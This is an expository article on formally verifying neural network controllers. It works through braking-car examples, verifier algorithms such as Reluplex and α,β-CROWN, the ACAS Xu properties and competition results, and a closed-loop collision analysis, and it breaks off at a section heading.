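# Verifying the control logic of a neural network on the assumption that its components work

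## What is checked and what is assumed

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that turns measurements of a physical system, called the plant, into commands for it, such as how hard a car should brake or which way an aircraft should turn. Sensors take the measurements, and actuators such as brakes or valves carry out the commands. The plant then moves to a new state, the sensors measure it, and the cycle repeats, often many times a second. The control logic is the mapping from measurements to commands that the network has learned.

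Engineers can try to prove mathematically that the control logic keeps the system it controls out of danger. A proof is appealing because road testing can establish so little. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) estimates that a car would have to drive some 30 billion miles to support, by statistics alone, a claim of fewer than one fatality per billion hours of driving. Any change to the car's planning software would mean starting the test again. Retraining a network is such a change. A proof covers every situation in a stated set, but only within a mathematical model that relies on assumptions about the sensors, the brakes and the computer.

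### The loop and the safety claim

Divide time into steps and write s(t) for the state of the plant at step t, that is, the list of numbers that describes it. The whole loop then fits in one line:

s(t+1) = f( s(t), N( h( s(t) ) ) )

The function h represents the sensors and turns the state into measurements. The network N turns those measurements into a command. The function f represents the plant and its actuators, and computes the next state from the present state and the command. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state holds the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. An ideal sensor returns exactly d and v, and f contains the laws of motion and the strength of the brakes. If full braking slows the car by 8 m/s every second and a step lasts 0.1 s, one step of full braking lowers v by 0.8 m/s and d by 0.1·v − 0.04 metres.

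The safety claim needs two sets of states, the allowed starting states I and the unsafe states U:

for every s(0) in I and every t ≥ 0, s(t) is not in U, given h and f.

A proof of this claim holds for the h and f in the model. Other sensors or other brakes need another proof.

"Safety" here has the narrow meaning given in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023): nothing bad ever happens. For instance, the distance between a vehicle and an obstacle always stays above some minimum. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues add that industrial safety requirements can include deadlines or the absence of oscillations. A car that never moves is safe in the narrow sense, which is why *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls a system safe only if every trajectory also reaches a goal.

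The braking car is simple enough to verify by hand. It drives at 20 m/s, and the network computes a new command every 0.1 s. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 20²/(2·8) = 25 m to stop, and it covers 2 m between commands. The network must therefore command full braking at the first reading of 27 m or less. The previous reading was above 27 m, so the car still has more than 25 m left when braking starts. From then on, the remaining distance d and the stopping distance v²/16 shrink by the same amount, so d stays above v²/16 until the car stops. A condition like this, which holds at the start and which every control step preserves, is called an invariant.

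Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive a general formula for the gap a car must keep to the one in front:

d_min = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c), or zero if this is negative.

Here v is the speed of the rear car, ρ is its response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, and b is its minimum braking deceleration afterwards. The front car has speed w and maximum braking deceleration c. For a stationary obstacle (w = 0), no acceleration (a = 0), ρ = 0.1 s and b = 8 m/s², the formula gives 2 + 25 = 27 m.

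The model is an idealisation even when every component works. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) assume that the controller finishes its computation within one period and that the plant reacts instantly to a new command. They admit that the instant reaction is "not quite realistic", although it is a common assumption in such models. They keep the plant in continuous time and let only the controller run in steps, because an analysis that looks at the plant only at separate instants can miss a collision between two of them. At 20 m/s, for example, the car moves 2 m between steps, so such an analysis could miss a collision with a thin obstacle.

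### Checking the network alone and checking the loop

Open-loop verification checks a single pass through the network. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the usual form of the property: whenever the input x lies in a set X, the output F(x) lies in a set A. For the braking car, the property might be that the network outputs full braking at 20 m/s and any distance up to 27 m. This property includes no law of motion. Closed-loop verification checks the safety claim itself, which covers how the network and the plant affect each other over time.

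An open-loop result can support a closed-loop proof when combined with a separate model of the physics. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys when its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every 12 hours the network proposes a dose based on the patient's current vancomycin concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. An automatic solver checks that, for a single pass through the network, any permitted concentration plus the peak rise caused by the proposed dose stays below the toxic limit. A second, machine-checked proof shows by induction over the doses that the concentration then stays below the limit indefinitely. Its invariant is that the concentration is below the limit, and if this holds at one dose, it holds until the next. The result relies on a simplified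 model that treats the body as one well-mixed volume, and it assumes that the network receives the true concentration.

Many closed-loop tools instead compute the reachable set, which contains all states the system can get into from the allowed starting states. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes how these tools propagate an over-approximation of this set forward in time and check whether it overlaps the unsafe set. They use an over-approximation because the exact set is usually too complicated to compute, and a set that is too large will not miss a reachable unsafe state. However, Sirman and colleagues point out that the approximation errors compound from step to step, so such tools cannot give guarantees that hold for unlimited time.

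A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if it can always produce either a proof or a real counterexample, meaning a concrete input or trajectory that violates the requirement. Over-approximation makes a method sound but, on its own, incomplete, because when the enlarged set touches the unsafe region, the system may be unsafe or the set may just be too large. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compared a popular tool with their own sound method on a small rover with a neural network controller. The tool marked as possibly unsafe a region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one their method found. The extra starting states were safe, but the tool could not prove it. The standard remedy for networks, described by Akinwande and colleagues, is to split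 the problem into smaller pieces until each one yields a proof or a counterexample.

Simulation has the opposite weakness, since finding a bad trajectory shows that a system is unsafe, but, as Clavière and colleagues note, failing to find one never shows that it is safe. Lin and colleagues simulated a conventional controller for their rover, running 10,000 random trajectories from every state on a grid. These runs missed many unsafe states that the worst-case analysis had identified.

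### Nominal and functional safety

Suppose the network in the braking car correctly commands full braking 27 m from the obstacle, but the worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The car hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2·4·27), about 13.6 m/s. If the brakes instead work perfectly but the network has learned to brake only at 20 m, the car hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2·8·20), about 8.9 m/s. A proof about the network can't replace an inspection of the brakes, or vice versa, because each can address only one of these two faults.

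The car industry usually calls these two concerns functional and nominal safety. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, functional safety deals with hardware failures and software bugs that could lead to a hazard, and established standards cover it. Nominal safety concerns whether the vehicle makes safe decisions, assuming its hardware and software run without error. They write that the most functionally safe vehicle in the world can still crash because of "bad logic in the code". They call functional safety necessary but not sufficient, and the worn brakes show that the same is true of nominal safety.

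Research has largely followed this division. Sogokon and colleagues place the absence of collisions, the most common formal requirement in the literature, under nominal safety, and many industrial requirements under functional safety. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) sorts 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 by theme, with the resilience of networks to failures and the safety properties of the control software as separate themes.

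### Where errors from training belong

The late-braking network doesn't fit this scheme neatly. In a hand-written program, a bug is a place where the code departs from its specification, and bad logic is a specification that leads to unsafe driving. A trained network usually has no full specification. Clavière and colleagues observe that its designers generally express what they expect of it as a set of example data. These examples specify the behaviour only at those points, so nobody has written down what would count as a bug for any other input.

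A learned error is arguably still a software fault. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) argues this from IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety that treats software faults as systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause and only a change to the design or the development process removes them. Biased training data and fragile models fit that description and so resemble classical bugs, although the standard does not explicitly classify machine learning. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses "fault" even more broadly, to include a mistake in specification or design.

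*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) takes a position in between. Its example is an aircraft braking system in which a network looks for "No Entry" signs in camera images and warns the crew as the aircraft taxis. Pai assumes a working, calibrated camera and uncorrupted data in the right order. Under these assumptions, a missed sign cannot be a random hardware failure. The network does not change after training, so if it misreads an image once, it will misread that image every time. Pai calls this insufficient performance. Yet he includes it with the hardware failures in a fault tree, a diagram of how individual failures combine into a hazard, and gives it a probability budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

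The probability in that budget is the chance of meeting images that the network gets wrong, not the chance of wear. Pai translates the budget into a requirement on the network. If six detections in twelve images suffice to confirm a sign, the network may miss the sign in at most one image out of ten. The calculation treats the twelve images as independent, which is a strong assumption for consecutive pictures of one sign, especially when the errors are systematic.

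The proof used to verify the control logic assumes that the software runs without error. If "error" included whatever the network has learned wrongly, the proof would assume what it is supposed to establish. This seems to be the decisive reason to count learned errors as part of the network's nominal behaviour. A defect in the program that computes N, or a changed bit in the memory that stores the weights, is a different kind of error, because the car then no longer runs the network that the engineers analysed. Imagining the same weights installed in a second car with new sensors, new brakes and a new computer separates the cases fairly well. The second car would still brake late if the network had learned to do so, but it would not have the first car's worn brakes or corrupted memory.

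### Fault tolerance as the same claim made many times

A component fault is a departure of a sensor, actuator, processor, memory or data link from its intended behaviour, and in the loop equation it changes one of the functions. Worn brakes change f. A stuck distance sensor replaces h with a function that returns the same distance whatever the true one is. A changed bit in memory turns N into a slightly different network. The fault model, written Φ, is the stated set of such changes that an analysis allows. For each fault φ in Φ, let h_φ, N_φ and f_φ be the functions with that fault in place. A system is fault tolerant with respect to Φ if

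for every φ in Φ, every s(0) in I and every t ≥ 0, s(t) is not in U, where s(t+1) = f_φ( s(t), N_φ( h_φ( s(t) ) ) ).

This is the earlier safety claim with one more "for every" in front. It also covers a fault that begins partway through a run, if the functions may change with t. Checking the control logic by itself is the case where Φ contains only "no fault". So a system that tolerates a fault model containing "no fault" is also nominally safe, but nominal safety does not imply safety under any other member of Φ.

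The effect of the extra quantifier depends on what Φ contains. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) uses a fault model in which each actuator keeps some fraction of its effectiveness, between a positive minimum and 1. Brakes that deliver 4 instead of 8 m/s² have a fraction of 0.5. If Φ contains every fraction from 0.5 to 1, the car needs 20²/(2·4) = 50 m to stop in the weakest case, plus 2 m for the decision interval, so the network has to brake 52 m from the obstacle. The car is then safe under the whole fault model, but when the brakes work fully, it stops at least 25 m short of the obstacle.

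Cautious assumptions often make a system less useful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss the example of a car following another whose true braking power it cannot know. If the front car brakes harder than the model assumed, the proof no longer applies and a collision is possible. Assuming unlimited braking power avoids this, but the following car must then treat every car ahead as a stationary object, and traffic no longer flows normally.

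Changing the braking distance cannot compensate for some faults. Suppose the sensor sticks at 60 m while the car drives at a steady 20 m/s. A network without memory then receives the same input and gives the same output at every step, so it brakes at once or not at all. Handling this fault requires something outside the network, such as a second sensor.

Much of functional safety aims to make faults rare, and a proof of the control logic complements that work. If the proof's assumptions fail with probability at most p on a given trip, and the system is safe whenever they hold, then the probability of reaching an unsafe state on that trip is at most p. Without the proof, that probability could exceed p, because the car might crash even when every component works.

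### Noise and delay

A healthy sensor is still slightly wrong, and a healthy computer still takes time. Analysts handle such imperfections by letting them range over a bounded set. In the model of Akinwande and colleagues the next state is

x + ( F(x) + B·u(x) + ε )·δ

where x is the present state, F the plant's own motion, u the network, B the matrix through which commands act on the plant, δ the length of a step and ε any disturbance from a set E. If E contains only zero, the model describes ideal conditions. Lin and colleagues write the loop almost as above, with an error e in the estimate of the state and a disturbance d acting on the plant, and they require safety for every e and d within their bounds.

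Formally this is a fault-tolerance claim again, with "for every error in E" in place of "for every fault in Φ". E is meant to contain the everyday behaviour of working components, while Φ contains departures from it. The engineer chooses the bound that separates a large error from a small fault. Small errors are easy to correct for. If the distance reading may be wrong by up to 1 m, the car should brake at a reading of 28 m. If the reading is exact but the command takes effect one step late, it should brake at 29 m.

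It is not easy to define when a component is working, as Lin and colleagues' analysis of a taxiing aircraft shows. A network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and where it is heading, and a simple formula turns these estimates into steering. The aircraft moves at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the centreline. The researchers measured the network's errors on simulated images and chose bounds that cover a given share of them. If the errors stay within bounds that cover up to 99.68% of those observed, an aircraft that starts on the centreline provably stays on the runway for the 20 seconds they examined. With bounds that cover 99.7%, the same controller is unsafe in the worst case, presumably because the rarest errors are much larger than the rest. The proof does not cover errors outside the bounds, which may occur even when the camera and the computer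 are working normally.

Delay raises the same problem. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, count timeliness as part of nominal safety, because a car whose hardware and software work without error can still crash if a decision comes too late. They recorded over 200 hours of driving by a fleet of self-driving test cars. Perception, the processing of sensor data into a picture of the surroundings, took up 74% of the computing system's response time. Processing steps typically took longest in heavy traffic and in near-accidents, so a bound on delay measured on quiet roads would probably be too short in the traffic where it matters most.

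## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking the network by itself

Since 2017, researchers have tested open-loop verification on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that gives drones turn instructions to avoid other aircraft. The prototype's networks are small and their inputs have a clear physical meaning, so it is fairly easy to see what a proof about them establishes.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

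Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. The designers of its successor, ACAS X, modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a series of decisions under uncertainty. They computed in advance which instruction, or advisory, best balances the risk of collision against the nuisance of needless alerts. In ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, the table of precomputed answers is more than 2 GB, which Clavière and colleagues describe as too large for older aircraft computers. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tries to verify an early prototype that needs less than 3 MB.

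Seven inputs describe an encounter between the drone and another aircraft, the intruder:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the drone's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's heading
- v_own, the drone's speed
- v_int, the intruder's speed
- τ, the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advisory

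The system can issue five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The network computes a score for each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

The last two inputs, τ and the previous advisory, determine which network is used. With nine values of τ from 0 to 100 seconds and five possible previous advisories, there are 45 networks, and each takes the other five inputs. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units, with 13,305 weights and biases in total. The 45 networks together have about 600,000 weights and biases, which take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each.

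Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient for the networks because the inputs vary continuously, so a network could give a wrong advisory for an input between any two tested points.

### Writing a requirement as a formula

Katz and colleagues wrote ten open-loop properties for ACAS Xu, each with limits on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the drone:

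if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. A relative heading close to π (about 3.14) means the aircraft are flying in opposite directions.

The verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input within the limits that violates the property. It adds four inequalities to the input limits, requiring the score for "clear of conflict" to be no higher than any other score, and looks for an input that satisfies both the limits and the inequalities. If the verifier can show that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs within the limits.

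Katz and colleagues checked property 3 on 42 of the 45 networks. They left out the three used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and τ is 60 seconds or more, presumably because "clear of conflict" can be the right answer when the aircraft will stay at different heights for another minute.

Every condition in this formula is linear, meaning it involves only sums of variables multiplied by constants. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a follow-up to the Reluplex paper, covers only such properties and notes that many properties of interest have this form.

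### Cases and bounds

The network's units make verification difficult. Each computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active if z is positive, in which case it passes z on unchanged, and inactive if z is negative, in which case it outputs 0. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can find a violation or rule it out. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of states, about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

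Verifiers cope by discarding many combinations at once. A network with two units is enough to show how. Let

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between −1 and 2,

and let the requirement be y ≤ 1.5. The true maximum of y is 1, but the verifier has to establish this without trying every x.

Interval bound propagation is the method that takes the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound on each unit's output in turn. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is too loose to show that the difference stays within 1.5. It combines an output of 2 from the first unit with an output of 0 from the second, which cannot occur together, because the first unit reaches 2 only at x = 2, where the second outputs 1.

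We can split the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on. For x ≤ 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so y ≤ 1. For x ≥ 1, both units are active and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The requirement therefore holds over the whole range. The second case needs the algebra because plain intervals for x between 1 and 2 again give y ≤ 2. Intervals take less computation but need more cuts. Here, another cut at x = 1.5 would lower the bound to exactly 1.5 on each piece.

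Better bounds can make the cut unnecessary. *α,β-CROWN*, the verifier that Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain in a tutorial, encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper line for the first unit is ⅔·(x + 1) and the lower line for the second is α·(x − 1). Hence

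y ≤ ⅔·(x + 1) − α·(x − 1).

With α = 0, this again gives only y ≤ 2. With α = ⅔, the x cancels and y ≤ 4/3, which proves the requirement without a split. The program uses a gradient method to search for good slopes. No slope gives a bound below 4/3 here, so proving y ≤ 1.2 would still require a split.

Branch and bound splits the problem into pieces, bounds each piece, and splits again wherever the bound is inconclusive. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, describes verifiers as combinations of a "propagator", which passes a set of inputs through the network, and a "partitioner", which divides the set. The two are combined because, as Everett notes, these bounds get looser as the set of inputs grows.

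### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, delays the splits as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming that starts from a trial solution and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex represents each unit by two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after it, and temporarily allows the second to differ from the ReLU of the first.

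In the two-unit example, the algorithm would look for an x with y above 1.5. It might begin with x = 0, a first output of 1.6 and a second output of 0. These values satisfy the linear equations and give y = 1.6, but the first unit should output 0 when x = 0. Reluplex can repair this by changing x to 1.6. The second unit should then output 0.6, and correcting it lowers y to 1, which is no longer above 1.5. When the number of repairs to one unit reaches a limit, which Katz and colleagues set at five, the algorithm splits on that unit. Here y cannot exceed 1 in either state of the second unit, so no counterexample exists.

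Two additions avoid most of the work on large networks. The algorithm keeps tightening the bounds on each variable, and a unit whose input is always positive or always negative within those bounds needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after the algorithm had split about 10% of the units, the bounds made it unnecessary to split the rest. The algorithm also traces each contradiction back to its cause. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused it, the algorithm can abandon the last three at once.

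Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. The best of the others, the commercial solver Gurobi, answered three and ran out of time whenever it had to split into cases.

### Which properties held

The ten properties led to 171 checks, since some apply to many networks and others to only one. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. Each time in the table below is the total for all the networks in that row, excluding runs that timed out.

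| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved on all | 7.8 hours |
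| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved on all | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
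| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 was a real error. The network's advisory at that input differed from the original table's, which confirmed a discrepancy also seen in simulations. Katz and colleagues write that retraining will address it.

Run time depends heavily on how many situations a property covers. Property 3 covers a narrow band of distances and directions, and its proofs took 11 minutes per network on average. Property 1 covers every direction and every heading, and its proofs averaged 2 hours and 40 minutes. Property 7 covers all directions and headings, all distances up to 60,760 feet and the full range of speeds, and Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove it.

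The same pattern appears in another robustness test, in which Katz and colleagues asked whether a small change to a given input could alter the best advisory. For one of their five inputs, proving that no change of up to 0.01 could do so took 6 seconds, while proving it for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. For another input, Reluplex found a change of no more than 0.05 that altered the advisory and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could.

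### What current verifiers can handle

Newer programs usually look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. Li and colleagues describe three stages. The program first tries many inputs and uses gradients to push them towards a violation. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole input region in one pass. If these bounds are inconclusive, it starts branch and bound, which continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

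One pass of bounds takes about as much computation as a gradient during training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces of the input region at once. The program can cut each piece along its longest side. It often works better to cut along the input for which the slope of the linear bound times the width of the piece is greatest, because that input contributes most to the looseness of the bound. Cutting the input region suits networks like those of ACAS Xu, which have only five inputs. For larger networks, some verifiers split on the states of individual units instead, as Reluplex does.

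Researchers compare these programs every year in a competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 ranking lists 13 programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main track had 3,373 problems and that *α,β-CROWN* came first, with 3,164 solved, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182.

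The ten ACAS Xu properties are still among the competition problems. They now make up 186 checks because the organisers apply the first four properties to all 45 networks. Each program has 116 seconds per check, whereas Reluplex took 50 hours on property 6 alone.

The competition results also suggest how much branching contributes. The organisers entered a deliberately simple program that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never branches. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but completed only 544 proofs. Running without a graphics processor may explain part of the gap.

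A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, and some mid-sized image classifiers are among the hardest. In tests run by the proposer of one set of problems, *α,β-CROWN* timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 checks of six such classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. Widening one of the networks raised its share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%. Controllers like ACAS Xu, with few inputs and thousands of parameters, are much closer to what verifiers can handle, at least for a single pass through the network.

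A verifier is a program and may contain errors. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, yet 8 of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. One program did so 955 times, in part because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The winner had one such result, and the runner-up, *Vibecheck*, had none, although its developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months.

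These counts probably miss some false proofs. The organisers can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but they usually have no independent way to check a proof. They discover a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample or if the correct answer is known in advance, as it is for a few artificial problems. Rounding errors may also cause false proofs. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of requiring verifiers to produce proofs that others can check.

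### Who writes the properties

A verifier can check only the properties someone has written down, and property 2 shows how hard it is to write good ones. It requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advisory when the intruder is more than ten miles away and much slower than the drone. Of 36 networks, 35 violated this seemingly uncontroversial requirement. Katz and colleagues report that the violations were later judged acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

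Their explanation shows why the previous advisory beats "clear of conflict". It is less clear why "clear of conflict" should also rank below turns in the opposite direction. The practical harm may be small, since only the lowest score affects the drone and a needless turn far from other traffic is mostly a nuisance. Still, the proof technique could not establish whether the network or the property was wrong, so the engineers had to decide that after seeing the result.

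Properties can also cover very little of a network's domain. If the ranges in property 7 are taken as the full domain, property 3 covers about one forty-millionth of its volume. Volume is a crude measure, because head-on encounters matter far more than most others, but the ten properties leave most of the domain unexamined. Katz and colleagues also checked each of properties 5 to 10 on only one of the 45 networks.

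The original table, which the networks are meant to imitate, is an incomplete specification because it fixes the answer only at its grid points. Katz and colleagues mention that the networks can sometimes do better than the table because they vary smoothly between those points. Requiring exact agreement with the table would then count some improvements as errors.

### One decision at a time

Even a complete list of correct properties would cover only single advisories. Property 3 applies when the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone about 22 feet to the side, and Clavière and colleagues count any approach within 500 feet as a collision. If the aircraft are at the same height, the proof of property 3 therefore guarantees a sensible advisory when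 no advisory can prevent a collision. Property 5 applies even later, when the intruder is between 250 and 400 feet away and already within the 500-foot collision radius.

Whether the drone gets into such a position depends on all the earlier advisories. Suppose the system alternated every second between commanding a strong left turn and a strong right turn. Each command might satisfy every property that applies to it, but the drone's heading would never change by more than 3 degrees. A proof that rules this out has to account for the motion of both aircraft and the switching between the 45 networks.

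The proofs also concern only the numbers that reach the network, which may differ from the true situation. If the radar reports an intruder at 5,000 feet when it is really at 1,700, property 3 does not constrain the advisory, because the reported distance is outside the property's limits. An open-loop proof therefore remains valid when a sensor fails, but only because it is not a proof about the aircraft. Katz and colleagues left to future work whether following the advisories avoids collisions, and later closed-loop analysis of these networks found cases in which it does not.

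## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking the network together with the aircraft

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, combined the 45 networks with equations for the motion of both aircraft and tried to prove that no collision can happen. They found encounters in which the advisories lead to a collision, even with sensors and manoeuvres modelled as perfect.

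### The ideal encounter

Bak and Tran make five assumptions:

- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The drone also keeps a constant speed, and it receives a new advisory every second.
- Weak and strong turns have exactly their nominal rates, and "clear of conflict" leaves the drone's heading unchanged.
- The sensors have no noise.
- The drone follows every advisory exactly and at once.

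Each encounter begins with the aircraft farther apart than the networks' range of 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles). The drone can fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. A collision occurs if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when no vertical separation is left. In some encounters both aircraft stay at the same height, and the controller uses only 5 of the 45 networks. In others the vertical separation is shrinking, so the controller switches networks as τ, the time until vertical separation is lost, counts down to zero.

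Bak and Tran admit that several of these assumptions are fairly strong. Real intruders turn, pilots react late and sensors are noisy. But they argue that a collision avoidance system should be safe at least under ideal conditions, and a proof would have to start with those conditions.

### Rounding the state

A closed-loop proof has to follow the network through dozens of successive decisions, each of which depends on the one before. Bak and Tran avoid reasoning about the inside of the network by changing the system slightly. Before each decision, they round, or quantize, the state of the encounter to a five-dimensional grid. The dimensions are the intruder's position relative to the drone (two numbers), the drone's heading relative to the intruder's, and the two speeds. All states in one cell of the grid then produce the same network input, so running the network once gives the advisory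 for the whole cell.

Suppose the grid spacing for positions is 500 feet and the intruder is 1,100 feet west and 100 feet south of the drone. The intruder's cell stretches from 1,000 to 1,500 feet west and from 0 to 500 feet south. The network receives the centre of the cell, 1,250 feet west and 250 feet south, which is 1,275 feet from the drone instead of the true 1,105. A finer grid reduces this error, but halving the spacing in all five dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 32.

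The rounded controller behaves like a large lookup table. Checking it requires only that the network can be run, so the network's size and the type of its units hardly matter. The method needs the network to have few inputs, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Backwards from the collision

Forward reachability computes which states the system can reach from its allowed starting states. Backward reachability works back from the unsafe states to find the states that could lead to them. The system is safe if none of these is an allowed starting state.

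In one hypothetical collision, the intruder is flying east at 1,100 feet per second and the drone, 300 feet north of it, is flying north at 200 feet per second with the advisory "clear of conflict". One second earlier, the intruder was 1,100 feet farther west and the drone 200 feet farther south. The drone could have reached the collision this way only if the network would have issued "clear of conflict" in that earlier position. If the network would have commanded a turn, the algorithm drops the case.

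The algorithm does this for whole regions of states at once:

1. It divides the unsafe states into pieces. Each piece has a small range of positions, headings and speeds, one advisory that the drone has just followed, and one of the two vertical situations.
2. For each piece, it computes all states from which that advisory leads into the piece within one second.
3. It lists the grid cells that these earlier states occupy and runs the network on each. Which network applies depends on the advisory before that, so the algorithm tries all five possibilities.
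4. It keeps the cells in which the network issues the required advisory and discards the others.
5. If a kept cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, the algorithm has found a path from an allowed starting state to a collision. Otherwise it repeats the procedure from step 2 with the states it kept.

The second step involves no approximation. Bak and Tran describe the two aircraft by eight numbers, the position and velocity of each in two directions. While the turn rate c stays constant, these numbers change according to a linear equation with a matrix A_c, and the state one second earlier is

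s(t−1) = e^(−A_c) · s(t),

where e^(−A_c) is the matrix exponential, which runs the motion backwards. A linear map turns a region with flat faces into another region with flat faces, so the algorithm can represent the predecessors exactly.

The search through a piece ends when no predecessors remain. A path could in theory lead back forever without leaving the networks' range, but Bak and Tran never saw this happen. A successful search therefore covers encounters of any length, whereas forward methods usually stop after a fixed number of steps.

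### What the two theorems cover

Bak and Tran prove that if the search finds no path from any piece back to a starting state, the rounded system has no collisions. They suppose that a collision happens anyway and trace it backwards. Its last state lies in one of the pieces, because the pieces cover all unsafe states. The state before it lies among the computed predecessors, in a cell where the network issued the required advisory, so the search kept that cell. The same holds for every earlier state back to the start, so the search would have found the path.

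If the search does find a path, that path may exist only because of the rounding, so they replay its starting state with the original networks. If no collision follows, they halve one of the grid spacings and search again. Their second theorem states that this process ends either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a real collision in the original system.

The main case in the argument is a small ball of starting states that all receive the same sequence of advisories and all end in a collision. Because the motion is reversible, the ball corresponds to a region of unsafe states that also has volume. Once the pieces are small enough, one of them fits inside that region, and any path the algorithm traces back from that piece leads to the ball. For collisions that occur only at isolated points, Bak and Tran rely on the finite precision of computer arithmetic, and they concede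 that this case is less practical.

Bak and Tran call the second theorem completeness, but it is weaker than completeness in the usual sense. A real collision proves that the original networks are unsafe, but a proof that the rounded system is safe does not prove that the original networks are safe, because they might still fail at a point that the grid skips.

### Collisions within a minute

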